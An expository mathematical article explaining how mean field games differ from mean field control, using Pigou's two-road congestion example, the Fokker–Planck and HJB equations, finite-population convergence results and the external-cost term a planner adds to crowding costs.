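# Mean field control and mean field games: why a planner's congestion cost differs from an individual's

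## Background: crowds, costs and the two equations

Mean field games and mean field control are mathematical theories of very large populations of identical decision makers. In both, an agent (a pedestrian or a driver, say) moves through a space, incurs a cost for its effort and for the crowding it meets, and is too small to change the crowd by itself. In a mean field game, each agent minimises its own cost and takes the crowd as given. In mean field control, a single planner chooses one rule for everybody to minimise the population's average cost. Where crowding is costly, the two solutions usually differ, because an agent that enters a busy place slows down the people already there, and only the planner takes their delay into account.

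### Pigou's two roads

Economists knew about this difference long before anyone wrote equations for moving crowds. In the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou described two roads between the same two places. Drivers who choose freely spread out until driving is equally troublesome on both. Pigou noted that moving a few carts off one road might make driving much easier for those who stayed, and only slightly harder for those on the other road.

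Pigou gave no figures and meant the passage to illustrate industries with diminishing returns. McDonald (2013) recounts in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* that Pigou dropped the two roads from the second edition after the economist Frank Knight strongly criticized the argument in 1924. In the 1950s, transport economists took up Knight's own version of the example, in which a narrow, good road gets congested and a broad, bad one never does.

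*Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) gives the usual numbers. The first road takes time m when a share m of the drivers uses it, and the second takes time 1 however many use it.

Suppose the drivers choose for themselves. As long as anyone is on the second road, m is below 1, so the first road is quicker and that driver would rather be on it. Everyone therefore ends up on the first road, with a travel time of 1. No driver can shorten their trip by switching alone, since the second road also takes 1.

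A planner looks at the average cost instead. A share m of the drivers pays m each and the remaining 1 − m pay 1 each, which comes to

m² + (1 − m).

The derivative of the average cost is 2m − 1, which is zero at m = 1/2, where the average cost is 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75. When people choose freely, the average cost is 1, a third higher.

| Share m on the first road | Time each of them pays | Average cost over all drivers | Rate at which more drivers there add to the first road's total (2m) |
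|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.8125 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.8125 | 0.5 |

So the driver compares m with 1, and the planner compares 2m with 1. The second m is the cost that a driver imposes on others by slowing them down. If a tiny extra share ε of drivers joins the first road, its total cost rises from m² to (m + ε)², an increase of 2mε plus a negligible ε². Half of the 2mε is the time the newcomers themselves spend on the road. The other half is the delay to the share m of drivers who were already there, whose trips each get longer by ε.

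This cost remains even when each driver is negligible. With N drivers, one more on the first road lengthens the trip by only 1/N, but mN people bear that delay, so the total is mN times 1/N, or m, however large N is.

The same argument works if the travel time is c(m) instead of m. The road's total cost is then m·c(m), and its derivative is c(m) + m·c′(m). The first term is the driver's own travel time, and the second is the number of people on the road times the rate at which each person's travel time rises with m. Roughgarden calls this sum the marginal cost of the road. In McDonald's algebra, Knight's condition for efficient traffic sets the same sum on the congested road equal to the cost of the free one.

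In this example, the planner's split leaves nobody worse off, since half the drivers still have a travel time of 1 and the rest now have a travel time of 1/2. This can change if the second road also congests. Suppose its travel time were 0.5 + (1 − m). Drivers choosing freely would settle at m = 0.75, with a travel time of 0.75 on both roads. The planner would choose m = 0.625, which raises the travel time on the second road to 0.875. The planner accepts this because it considers only the average, and the total loss to drivers on the second road is smaller than the total gain to the others. In both versions, the planner's split would not last without a toll or some other device, because a driver on the slower road could save time by switching.

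### A crowd that moves

Pigou's drivers choose once, but a person walking out of a stadium keeps choosing, and the crowd ahead in two minutes depends on what other people are doing now. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2024) uses crowd motion as its typical example. Each agent controls its velocity and wants to reach a target with little effort, but dense regions require extra effort or slow it down.

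To describe this, give each agent a position X at time t, let it choose a velocity a (its *action*), and let small random disturbances push it about:

dX = a dt + √(2ν) dW.

Here W is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random jitter. Over a short time h, the agent moves by a·h plus a random step with mean zero and variance 2νh in each direction. If ν = 0, the agent goes exactly where it steers. A *rule* α(t,x) prescribes an action for every time and position.

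The crowd is described by a *density* m(t,x). Its integral over a region is the share of the population in that region at time t, so its integral over the whole space is 1. When infinitely many agents follow the same rule, each with its own independent noise, the randomness averages out and the density is predictable, even though each agent's path is not. The density describes both the share of the crowd near x and the probability that one typical agent is near x. Much of the theory's convenience comes from switching between these two interpretations.

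Replacing the crowd with a density relies on two assumptions, which Laurière (2025) calls homogeneity and anonymity in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games beyond Perfect Homogeneity*. Homogeneity means that all agents have the same dynamics and cost functions. Anonymity means that an agent responds to how many others are at a place, not to which ones.

### The forward equation

Take a small patch of ground. The number of people on it changes for two reasons. People walk in and out, and the noise scatters them, on balance from denser places to thinner ones. The *Fokker–Planck equation* puts these two effects together:

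∂m/∂t = νΔm − div(mα), with m(0,x) = m₀(x).

The term div(mα) is the net rate at which people walk away from a point. The Laplacian Δm, a sum of second derivatives, is positive where the average density nearby is higher than at the point itself, and there the noise brings in more people than it takes away. Nobody appears or vanishes, so the integral of m stays at 1.

Two simple cases on a line show what the terms do. If everyone walks at the same constant velocity without noise, the density moves along the line without changing shape. If there is noise but no one walks, a clump spreads out and its variance grows by 2ν per unit of time.

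The equation runs forward in time. The initial density m₀ and the rule α determine all later densities, regardless of who chose the rule or why. The game and the planner's problem therefore share this equation and can differ only in how α is chosen.

### The backward equation

While it moves, an agent pays a *private cost* L(x,a,m) per unit of time, which depends on its position, its action and the density. A common form is

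L(x,a,m) = ½|a|² + f(x,m),

with effort in the first part and crowding in the second. In the simplest case f is the density at the agent's own position, which makes it a moving version of Pigou's first road. At the final time T the agent also pays a terminal cost g, for instance for the distance it still has to go. (In some models g depends on the crowd as well.)

Now fix the crowd, so that m(t,x) is a known function, and let u(t,x) be the lowest expected cost still to come for an agent at x at time t. An agent that behaves optimally has to choose well over the next short interval h and then carry on optimally from wherever it lands:

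u(t,x) = minimum over a of { L(x,a,m)·h + expected value of u(t+h, X at t+h) }.

Up to terms much smaller than h, the expected value on the right is

u + h·(∂u/∂t + a·∇u + νΔu),

where ∇u is the gradient of u. The term νΔu comes from the noise. The random step averages zero, so its first-order effect disappears, but its variance 2νh multiplies half of each second derivative. Subtract u from both sides, divide by h and let h shrink to zero. What remains is the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation*, or HJB equation:

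∂u/∂t + νΔu + H(x,m,∇u) = 0, with u(T,x) = g(x),

where H, the *Hamiltonian*, collects everything that depends on the action:

H(x,m,p) = minimum over a of { L(x,a,m) + a·p }.

The Hamiltonian is the lowest sum of current cost and change in future cost that an agent can achieve through its choice of action. It appears in the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, which is solved backward in time from T, when the only remaining cost is the terminal cost g.

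When effort is quadratic, the expression ½|a|² + a·p is smallest at a = −p, where it equals −½|p|², so H(x,m,p) = f(x,m) − ½|p|². Setting p = ∇u gives the best action, −∇u. *Mean Field Games and Applications* (Achdou and Laurière, 2020) gives the same result for this case. The agent moves in the direction in which the remaining cost u falls fastest, and moves faster where u is steeper. More generally, when H is smooth, its derivative with respect to p is the best action.

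Sign conventions vary between authors, which makes formulas confusing to compare. From here on, agents minimise costs and H is the minimum above, as in *Control of McKean-Vlasov Dynamics versus Mean Field Games* (Carmona, Delarue and Lachapelle, 2012). Laurière (2021), in *Numerical Methods for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Type Control*, and Achdou and Laurière define H as the maximum of the negated expression, so their H is minus this one, and the equations agree once the sign is flipped.

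### Equilibrium and optimum

So far the crowd was fixed. But the crowd consists of agents who are all solving the same problem, so the density in the HJB equation should be the one that their best actions produce. For the game with quadratic effort this gives a pair of equations:

∂u/∂t + νΔu − ½|∇u|² + f(x,m) = 0, with u(T,x) = g(x),

∂m/∂t − νΔm − div(m∇u) = 0, with m(0,x) = m₀(x).

The first equation depends on m and is solved backward from the end of the period, while the second depends on u and is solved forward from the beginning, so a single pass through time can't solve both.

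A solution of the two equations describes an *equilibrium*, under the usual conditions that make the HJB equation's rule optimal. The rule is a best response to the density, and the density results from everyone following the rule. No agent can then lower its own cost by changing its behaviour alone, just as no driver could when everyone was on Pigou's first road.

Real crowds are finite, so one person does shift the density slightly. Under suitable conditions, this matters little in a large crowd. Laurière explains in the 2025 overview that if N players all use the equilibrium rule of the infinite game, each could gain at most ε by deviating, and ε goes to zero as N grows.

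The planner's objective is the *total cost*, which is the private cost averaged over the population:

∫∫ L(x, α(t,x), m(t,·)) m(t,x) dx dt + ∫ g(x) m(T,x) dx.

Here m changes with α through the Fokker–Planck equation instead of staying fixed. A *social optimum* is a common rule that minimizes the total.

The density appears twice in the running part of this expression, inside L as the crowding an agent meets and outside L as the number of agents who bear the cost. These correspond to the two factors of m in Pigou's m², where differentiating the product gave m + m. Changing the density here likewise changes both who bears the cost and how much everyone else bears. Only the first effect concerns an agent in the game. The second becomes an extra term in the planner's backward equation.

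A social optimum never has a higher total cost than an equilibrium, because the planner could have chosen the equilibrium rule. Laurière adds in the 2021 notes that the optimum's cost is in general strictly lower. If crowding affects neither costs nor movement, however, the planner has nothing to correct and the two problems coincide.

### Where the two theories come from

Two groups introduced mean field games independently: Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions in France, and Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines in the engineering literature. *Optimal Control and Mean Field Games* (Cardaliaguet, 2012) dates both groups' ideas to 2006. Huang, Malhamé and Caines used the term "Nash certainty equivalence principle", but "mean field games" became the usual name.

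The term "mean field" comes from physics, where a mean field replaces the separate forces of a huge number of particles. *Mean field games* (Lasry and Lions, 2007) makes the analogy with statistical mechanics explicit. Its players are rational and have limited information, and each bases its choices on large-scale information that results from everyone's actions.

Before mean field games, Robert Aumann had worked on games with a continuum of players in the 1960s and David Schmeidler in the 1970s. According to Laurière and colleagues, a mean field game instead follows one representative agent who faces a distribution, without representing the continuum itself. This avoids some awkward mathematics about infinitely many random variables, which matters most when the players move at random over time.

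Mean field control is also called the control of McKean–Vlasov dynamics. A McKean–Vlasov equation describes random motion that depends on the probability distribution of the moving object itself. Carmona and colleagues relate mean field control to mean field games by the order of two steps: optimising, and letting the number of players N go to infinity. If each player optimises against the others first and N then goes to infinity, the result is a mean field game. If N goes to infinity first, with everyone using the same rule, and someone then optimises that rule, the result is mean field control. The order matters because an individual who deviates in a large game barely changes the distribution, whereas a change in the common rule moves everybody.

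In 2012 they still described this control problem as "not understood in general". Alain Bensoussan, Jens Frehse and Phillip Yam published a book on it in 2013, under the name mean field type control, and René Carmona and François Delarue published a larger one in 2018. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) develops a discrete-time version in which a central planner can learn a good rule by trial and error in a simulator. The model also allows for common noise, meaning shocks that hit the whole population at once. These shocks do not average out, so the density becomes random and the planner has to respond as it changes.

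## Deciding which problem applies: equilibrium or optimum

An agent's cost depends on the rule it follows and on the crowd around it. In the game, an agent who considers another rule expects to meet the same crowd. In the planner's problem, another rule brings another crowd. To keep the two apart, take one agent who follows the rule α while the crowd moves along a path of densities m, and let

J(α; m) = expected value of { ∫ L(X, α(t,X), m(t,·)) dt + g(X at T) },

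with the integral running from time 0 to time T. Also let M(α) be the path of densities that the Fokker–Planck equation produces when everyone follows α.

### Two procedures

To solve the game:

1. Guess a path of densities m for the whole period.
2. Hold m fixed and find the rule α that minimises J(α; m). This is an ordinary control problem for a single agent.
3. Check whether M(α) equals m. If it does, α is an equilibrium. If it doesn't, the guess was wrong.

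To solve the planner's problem:

1. Pick a rule α.
2. Compute M(α), the crowd that this rule produces.
3. Evaluate J(α; M(α)), which is the total cost, and look for the α that makes it smallest.

In symbols, an equilibrium α* and a social optimum α° satisfy

J(α*; M(α*)) ≤ J(α; M(α*)) for every rule α,

J(α°; M(α°)) ≤ J(α; M(α)) for every rule α.

The consistency condition in the game only requires the forecast of the crowd to come true. It does not require the total cost to be low, and several forecasts may satisfy it.

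Pigou's roads give the smallest possible example. Let p be the probability that one driver takes the first road, and q the share of all drivers who take it. The first road takes time q and the second takes time 1, so the driver's expected time is

J(p; q) = pq + (1 − p).

To solve the game, we guess q and find the best p for that guess. For any q below 1, the best choice is p = 1, which doesn't match the guess. At q = 1 both roads take equally long, so p = 1 is as good as any other choice and matches the guess. The planner sets p = q before minimising, so J becomes the average cost over all drivers, which is lowest at q = 1/2.

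### Optimising first or taking the limit first

Carmona and colleagues start from a single game with N players, in which each player's movement and cost depend on the others only through the *empirical distribution*, the share of the N players at each position. They then draw a square diagram with two routes to a large-population solution. The routes differ in whether one optimises or lets N grow first, and this order distinguishes the two problems.

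One route is to find a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's rule is a best reply to the other players' rules, and then let N grow. To test whether a rule is a best reply, one changes it slightly for a single player. When N is large, this change hardly affects the empirical distribution, so step 2 of the game's procedure can hold the crowd fixed.

The other route lets N grow first, with every player following the same rule. The players' positions then become independent of one another, and the rule determines their distribution, which is the M(α) of the planner's procedure. Carmona and colleagues say that the diagram does not commute, because the first route ends in the mean field game and the second in mean field control.

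The order of optimising and taking the limit does not by itself separate the two problems. If a planner optimises for N agents jointly and N then goes to infinity, the limit is mean field control, even though the optimisation came first. *Limit Theory for Controlled McKean-Vlasov Dynamics* (Lacker, 2016) proved this under fairly general conditions. The order matters in the diagram because the finite problem there is a Nash equilibrium. For a real case, a more useful question is whose behaviour changes when a decision maker considers an alternative.

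### Why the external cost survives in a large crowd

An agent can impose a cost on the crowd even when its effect on each other agent is negligible. On Pigou's first road, each driver adds a delay of order 1/N to a number of drivers proportional to N, so the total delay that driver causes does not vanish as N grows. The same cancellation happens in more general models.

Suppose agent j's cost is F(x_j, x̄), where x_j is its position and x̄ is the average position of all N agents. Move agent i by a small distance δ. The average moves by δ/N, and two things follow:

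- Agent i's own cost changes by δ times the derivative of F in its own position, plus a term of order δ/N that comes through the average. The second part disappears as N grows, and an agent in a large game can ignore it.
- Each other agent's cost changes by δ/N times its own derivative of F in x̄. There are N − 1 such changes, so their sum is roughly δ times the *average* of that derivative over the crowd. This does not disappear.

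The argument holds for any smooth function of the empirical distribution, not just the average position. Carmona and Delarue (2013) prove in *Forward-Backward Stochastic Differential Equations and Controlled McKean Vlasov Dynamics* that the derivative of such a function with respect to one agent's position is 1/N times its derivative with respect to the distribution, evaluated at that position. Summing over the N agents' costs cancels the 1/N.

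At the social optimum, 100 drivers on Pigou's roads split evenly, with 50 on each. The first road takes 0.5 and the second takes 1. If one driver switches to the first road, it takes 0.51. That driver saves 0.49, but the 50 drivers already there lose 0.01 each, or 0.5 in total.

| Drivers N | Delay to each driver already on the first road | Their delays added up | Time saved by the driver who switches | Change in everyone's total time |
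|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.49 | +0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.4999 | +0.0001 |

### The temptation to leave the optimum

The saving in the table is 1/2 − 1/N, which grows with the population and approaches 0.5, so a larger population does not make the optimum stable. At the equilibrium of the infinite game, by contrast, the most that anyone can gain by deviating goes to zero as N grows, so this equilibrium describes self-interested behaviour more accurately in larger populations.

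At the equilibrium, all 100 drivers take the first road. If one moved to the second, that driver's travel time would still be 1, and the other 99 would save 0.01 each. This would reduce total travel time by 0.99, but the driver has no reason of their own to move.

The drivers have no reason to count other drivers' delays. If every driver wanted to minimise everyone's total time, the 50–50 split would hold, because any one driver switching would raise the total from 75 to 75.01. Team theorists call this *person-by-person optimality*, meaning that no member can improve the team's result by changing only their own behaviour. Huang, Sheu and Sun (2024), in *Mean field social optimization*, point out that such a solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which every agent takes the social cost as its own. Person-by-person optimality is weaker than social optimality because it doesn't rule out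 improvements that need several agents to change together.

In their model, an agent at position x chooses its action to minimise a sum of three terms:

- its current cost,
- the effect of its movement on its own future cost,
- the effect of its movement on the future costs of all the others, averaged over the crowd.

A self-interested agent would leave out the last one. Huang and colleagues prove, under regularity conditions, that when N agents use the resulting rule, no single agent could lower the social cost by more than an amount of order 1/N. The proof is delicate because the social cost is of order N, so with a thousand agents the error must be kept to roughly one part in a million of the total.

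### How well the limits describe finite populations

Both limit problems are approximations, so their value depends on how well their solutions work with N agents. The sharpest results are for *linear-quadratic* models, in which movement is linear in positions and actions, costs are quadratic, and the solutions come from ordinary differential equations.

For the game, *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Games* (Huang and Yang, 2021) compares one player's cost when all N players use the exact equilibrium of the finite game, when they all use the rule from the infinite game, and when that player switches to a best reply while the others keep the infinite game's rule. The three costs have the same limit, and a player who deviates from the infinite game's rule gains at most order 1/N. Earlier proofs for such models typically gave a weaker bound of order 1/√N, which for 10,000 players is a constant times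 0.01 instead of a constant times 0.0001.

It is harder to establish whether the equilibria of finite games approach those of the infinite game. Carmona and colleagues described this question as "widely open" in 2012. Huang and Yang cite a later proof by Cardaliaguet and others that, for games with common noise, the players' optimal costs converge in an averaged sense with an error of order 1/N.

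Lacker's theorem is the general result for the planner, who chooses a separate control for each of n agents and optimises the average over all of them. If these choices get closer to the best possible as n grows, the distribution of the agents' paths and actions approaches the set of optimal solutions of the limit problem. If there is only one optimum, the distribution converges to it. Conversely, every optimum of the limit problem can be approached by nearly optimal choices for finite populations. Under an additional convexity condition, the limit problem has an optimal rule that depends only on time and position. So in a very large crowd, giving every agent individual instructions would gain the planner almost nothing per agent over using a good common rule.

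Lacker assumes that costs and movement depend continuously on the distribution, so they change little when everybody moves a little. The simplest crowding cost, the density at the agent's exact position, fails this condition. A slight rearrangement of people can greatly change the density at a point, and N separate points don't have a density at all. A cost that depends on the crowd within a small neighbourhood, smoothly weighted by distance, can satisfy the condition and is arguably more realistic for pedestrians.

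Djete, Possamaï and Tan (2020), in *McKean-Vlasov optimal control*, noticed that one supporting step, the proof that ordinary and randomised controls are equivalent, relied on an incorrect result from an unpublished paper. They gave a different argument for the equivalence and extended the limit theorem to common noise.

Lacker's theorem doesn't give a speed of convergence. According to *Approximately optimal distributed controls for high-dimensional stochastic systems with pairwise interaction* (2025), the gap between the planner's best cost for N agents and the best cost in the limit is of order 1/N when costs are convex and smooth enough. Without such conditions the best possible rate can be slower, between N^(−1/d) and N^(−1/2), where d is the number of dimensions. The agents' positions may also converge more slowly than the cost, a distinction that *Sharp propagation of chaos for mean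 field Langevin dynamics, control, and games* (2026) makes for both games and control.

Planners again do better in linear-quadratic problems. Huang and Yang (2020), in *Linear quadratic mean field social optimization*, show that using the limit rule in a population of N raises the total cost by a bounded amount, so the loss per agent is of order 1/N. Bayraktar and Jian (2026), in *Uniform-in-time convergence and turnpike properties of linear-quadratic mean field control problems*, allow for common noise and compare each agent's position and action under the exact N-agent optimum with those in the limit problem. The mean-square difference is at most K/N at every moment, so the typical difference is of order 1/√N. The constant K doesn't depend on the length of the period, T. Earlier estimates generally allowed the error to grow with T, so they were of little use for a large population over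 a long time. When all the agents use the limit rule, with the actual population average as an input, the loss per agent over the whole period is at most KT/N.

These results for the planner compare one coordinated policy with another, so they don't imply that an individual would want to comply. Carmona and Delarue conclude that the planner's rule provides "approximate equilibria" for large games, but they define the term by minimising cost only over *exchangeable* strategies, those whose joint distribution stays the same when the agents swap names. All agents then have the same expected cost, and in practice they follow a common policy. Within this class, and under conditions that include convexity, the planner's rule is optimal up to an error of order N^(−1/(d+4)). In two dimensions, halving that error bound takes 64 times as many agents.

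For example, on Pigou's roads the planner's rule in the limit is to take the first road with probability 1/2. If 100 drivers each toss a fair coin, the number on the first road varies around 50, and the expected average travel time is 0.7525. The best possible value is 0.75, so the coin toss is nearly optimal as a common policy. But a driver who ignores the coin and always takes the first road expects a travel time of 0.505, a saving of 0.2475. The definition excludes this deviation because it breaks the symmetry between agents, but the ordinary definition of equilibrium allows it, so the planner's rule isn't close to an equilibrium in that sense.

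### Questions to ask of a real case

A company that routes its own warehouse robots faces the planner's problem, while commuters who choose their own routes are in a game. But routes chosen by a central program can still form an equilibrium. A navigation service that forecasts traffic and sends each user along the quickest route minimises J(α; m) for each user with m fixed. If the forecast comes true, the result is an equilibrium.

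What the planner can control also matters. *Limit theory for mean-field control problems with common noise adapted controls* (2025) considers a planner who sees every agent's state but must send all agents the same instruction, as a policy maker does with a universal policy. This planner can't send agents in different places in different directions, as a rule α(t,x) can, so the lowest achievable cost may be higher. In *A non-exchangeable mean field control problem with controlled interactions* (2025), the planner influences how strongly agents interact as well as how they move, and the problem with finitely many agents still converges to a mean field control problem.

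The choice of problem depends on whose costs the decision maker counts. Separate people can act as a planner would direct if each of them cares about the total cost, as in the team that Huang and colleagues describe. A delivery company with thousands of vans has good reason to count the delays its vans cause one another, but not the delays they cause other motorists. It therefore solves a planner's problem within its own fleet and takes part in a game with everybody else. Treating it as the planner for the whole road would overstate how much it counts other motorists' delays.

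Which problem applies depends partly on whether agents can deviate from the planner's rule. Robots follow the rule they are programmed with, but drivers asked to take the slow road can take the other one. When people are free to deviate, the equilibrium better predicts what will happen, and the optimum is a benchmark for what coordination could achieve. Lacker notes that several applications use mean field control to make this comparison.

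One can also measure the temptation directly. Solve the planner's problem, keep its density M(α°) fixed, and find the lowest cost that a single agent could achieve against it:

temptation = J(α°; M(α°)) − minimum over α of J(α; M(α°)).

Solving one more single-agent control problem shows how much one agent could lower its expected cost by deviating from the planner's optimum while everyone else follows it. If the reduction is zero, the optimum is also an equilibrium and needs no enforcement. On Pigou's roads with a very large number of drivers, where the optimum assigns each driver to a road by a coin toss, the reduction is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 for a driver who hasn't yet tossed the coin and 0.5 for one whom the coin has sent to the slow road.

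## Finding the cost one person imposes on the rest

In Pigou's example, a single number describes the crowd, the share m on the first road, and the planner differentiates m² to get the marginal cost 2m. When the crowd is spread over many positions, describing it takes a density. The planner still wants to know how fast the total cost rises when a few more people go to one place, but that rate now depends on the place, so the derivative is a function of position.

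### Adding a little mass at one place

Suppose 50% of a crowd is in room 1, 30% in room 2 and 20% in room 3, and each person's cost equals the share of the crowd in their own room. The total cost is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

We can increase room 1's share while keeping the total at 1 by taking 1% of the people in every room, including room 1, and putting them all in room 1. The shares become 0.505, 0.297 and 0.198, and the total cost rises to 0.38244. Dividing the increase in cost by 0.01 gives 0.244, which approaches 0.24 as the percentage moved shrinks toward zero. The corresponding limits for rooms 2 and 3 are −0.16 and −0.36.

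These three numbers are the *variational derivative* of the total cost. Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues (2015), in *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games*, define it for any quantity U that depends smoothly on the whole density, by mixing in a little of another density m′. It is the function δU/δm for which

[U((1 − s)m + s·m′) − U(m)] / s → ∫ (δU/δm)(m)(x) (m′ − m)(dx) as s → 0,

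whatever m′ is. In the calculation above, m′ had everybody in room 1. (For a density on a line, m(dx) means m(x)dx. For rooms, the integral is a sum.)

In practice there is a quicker way:

1. Replace m by m + εη, where η is a change that integrates to zero.
2. Differentiate with respect to ε and set ε = 0.
3. Write the result as the integral of some function of x times η. That function is the derivative.

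For ∫ m(x)² dx, step 2 gives ∫ 2m(x)η(x) dx, so the derivative is 2m(x). The crowd's average of a fixed function h, ∫ h(x) m(dx), has the derivative h(x). The average position x̄ is the case h(x) = x, so its derivative is x, and by the chain rule x̄² has the derivative 2x̄·x.

### The constant that does not matter

For the rooms, this recipe gives 2m, or 1, 0.6 and 0.4, instead of 0.24, −0.16 and −0.36. Each number is 0.76 higher, but both answers are correct. The change η sums to zero, so adding the same constant to the derivative in every room doesn't affect the result.

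The choice of constant amounts to a choice of where the newcomers come from:

| Where the newcomers come from | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 1 minus room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (the crowd grows slightly) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The same fraction of every room | 0.24 | −0.16 | −0.36 | 0.6 |
| The same number from every room | 0.33 | −0.07 | −0.27 | 0.6 |

Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues use the convention in the second row, where the derivative averages to zero over the crowd. *Entropy-Regularized Finite-State Mean Field Control* (Cohen and Priya, 2026) uses the one in the third row, where the plain sum over rooms is zero. *Bench-MFG* (2026), a set of test problems for learning algorithms, sets the crowd average to a chosen constant C.

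None of this affects behaviour, because a person can only move from one place to another, and the planner compares the two places. Moving people from room 1 to room 3 lowers the total cost by 0.6 per unit of mass under every convention. In continuous space the comparison is between neighbouring points, so only the slope of the derivative counts. Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues prove that if everyone at x shifts by a small step h·φ(x), then U changes by about

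h ∫ ∇(δU/δm)(m)(x) · φ(x) m(dx),

and the gradient of a constant is zero.

The same is true in Cohen and Priya's model, which has finitely many states. Their planner sets the rates at which people jump between states and is penalized for departing from given baseline rates. The best rate from state i to state j is the baseline rate times exp(−β(p_j − p_i)), where p is the derivative of the planner's lowest remaining cost and β is larger when the penalty is smaller. With β = 1, people jump to a state where p is 0.6 lower at about 1.8 times the baseline rate. Adding a constant such as 0.76 to p everywhere leaves this rate unchanged. The constant can vary over time, as *Mean Field Type Control Problems, Some Hilbert-space-valued FBSDEs, and Related Equations* (2023) allows, provided it is the same at every position at each moment.

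The constant is harmless only if the derivative covers every place where people could go, including home. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) gives an example with a single road, on which the trip costs each traveller x when a share x of the population travels. Suppose the value of the trip varies evenly from 0 to 1 across people. Left to themselves, people travel if the trip is worth more to them than x, so half of them go. The planner counts 2x for each traveller, so only the third who value the trip most should go. Total value minus total cost then rises from 0.125 to 0.167. Every traveller imposes the same cost on the others, but this cost is not a harmless constant, because someone who stays at home imposes none, and that difference changes who should travel.

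### The product rule

For a crowding cost f(x,m), the total is

F(m) = ∫ f(x,m) m(dx).

The density appears twice, as it did in Pigou's m². Replace m by m + εη and differentiate. One part of the result comes from the density outside f:

∫ f(x,m) η(dx).

The other comes from the density inside f. The cost of a person at y changes by ∫ (δf/δm)(y,m)(x) η(dx), and adding this up over everybody gives

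∫ [ ∫ (δf/δm)(y,m)(x) m(dy) ] η(dx).

So the derivative of the total cost at x is

f(x,m) + ∫ (δf/δm)(y,m)(x) m(dy).

The newcomer at x bears the cost f(x,m). The integral is the *external cost term*, where x is the newcomer's position and y ranges over the positions of the people who bear the resulting cost. Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2018), in *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria*, prove this formula and subtract the average cost ∫ f(x,m) m(dx) so that the derivative averages zero over the crowd.

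If 100 people are split 50, 30 and 20 among the three rooms, and each person's cost is the share of people in their own room, the costs add up to 38. When one person moves from room 1 to room 3, that person's cost falls from 0.5 to 0.21, a saving of 0.29. Costs fall by 0.01 for each of the 49 people left in room 1 and rise by 0.01 for each of the 20 already in room 3, so the others also save 0.29 in total. The sum of all costs falls by 0.58, close to the 0.6 from the derivative, and half of that reduction goes to people who didn't move.

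A result by Cohen and Priya supports calculating a newcomer's cost this way. They start from a system cost C(m) and consider a game in which an agent in state i incurs a cost equal to the derivative of C with respect to m_i. The planner's optimal path is an equilibrium of that game if baseline rates don't depend on the crowd and regularity and convexity conditions hold. With C = m₁² + m₂² + m₃², as in the rooms, the cost to each agent in state i would have to be 2m_i. A cost of only m_i leaves out the half that the agent imposes on others.

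The effort part of the private cost, ½|a|², does not depend on the crowd, so it adds nothing to the external cost unless crowding makes movement itself take more effort. The planner's backward equation adds the external cost to f as a running cost.

### Crowding at one's own position

If f depends only on the density at the agent's own position, a newcomer at x affects only the people at x. Spread a small share ε of the crowd over a short stretch of length w around x. The density there rises by ε/w, so each person's cost rises by f′(m)·ε/w. About m·w people are on the stretch, so together they pay m·f′(m)·ε. The length w cancels, and the planner counts the same sum as on a congested road:

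f(m) + m·f′(m).

Achdou and Laurière (2015), in *On the system of partial differential equations arising in mean field type control*, also get this form but call the step formal. Their general theory assumes that costs vary smoothly with the whole density, and a cost that depends on the density at a single point may not satisfy that assumption.

For a power cost f = c·m^k, the derivative is f′ = k·c·m^(k−1), so the external cost m·f′ is k·c·m^k, or k times the private cost. The planner counts both, which makes k + 1 times the private cost. This factor is 2 for a linear cost, 3 for a quadratic one and 5 for a fourth power. In general, the external cost divided by the private cost is m·f′/f, the percentage by which the cost rises when the density rises by 1%. For a power cost, that percentage is k at every density.

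If the private cost is f = m/(1 − m), which grows without limit as a room fills up, the external cost is 1/(1 − m) times the private cost. That makes it twice as large as the private cost in a half-full room and ten times as large in a room that is 90% full.

The factor k + 1 applies only to the part of the cost caused by crowding. Santambrogio (2020), in *Lecture notes on Variational Mean Field Games*, uses costs of the form V(x) + g(m(x)), where V depends on the place but not on how many people are there. Adding people doesn't change V, so the planner counts it once. If a trip takes 10 minutes on an empty road plus 5 minutes of delay, and the delay grows with the fourth power of traffic, the driver spends 15 minutes and the planner counts 10 + 5·5 = 35 minutes, rather than the 75 that would come from multiplying the whole trip by 5.

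### Crowding that reaches other positions

People can also bother others at a distance. Let φ(x,y) be the cost that a person at y causes for a person at x. Then

f(x,m) = ∫ φ(x,y) m(dy).

A newcomer at x costs each person at y the amount φ(y,x), with the arguments the other way round, so the planner counts

∫ [φ(x,y) + φ(y,x)] m(dy).

If φ is symmetric, any two people impose equal costs on each other, so the planner counts twice the private cost. Suppose the three rooms are in a row, and each person counts the people in their own room fully and those in a neighbouring room at half weight. The private costs are then 0.65, 0.65 and 0.35, and the planner counts 1.3, 1.3 and 0.7.

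Doubling fails if φ isn't symmetric. Suppose smoke drifts only from left to right, so each person counts their own room fully and the room on their left at half weight.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the crowd | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Private cost | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| External cost | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Planner's cost | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Room 2 is the worst room for an individual agent, but room 1 is the worst for the planner, because newcomers there add smoke to two rooms. Doubling the private cost would still have left room 2 as the worst. The private and external costs have the same average over the crowd, 0.485, because someone bears every cost that someone else causes.

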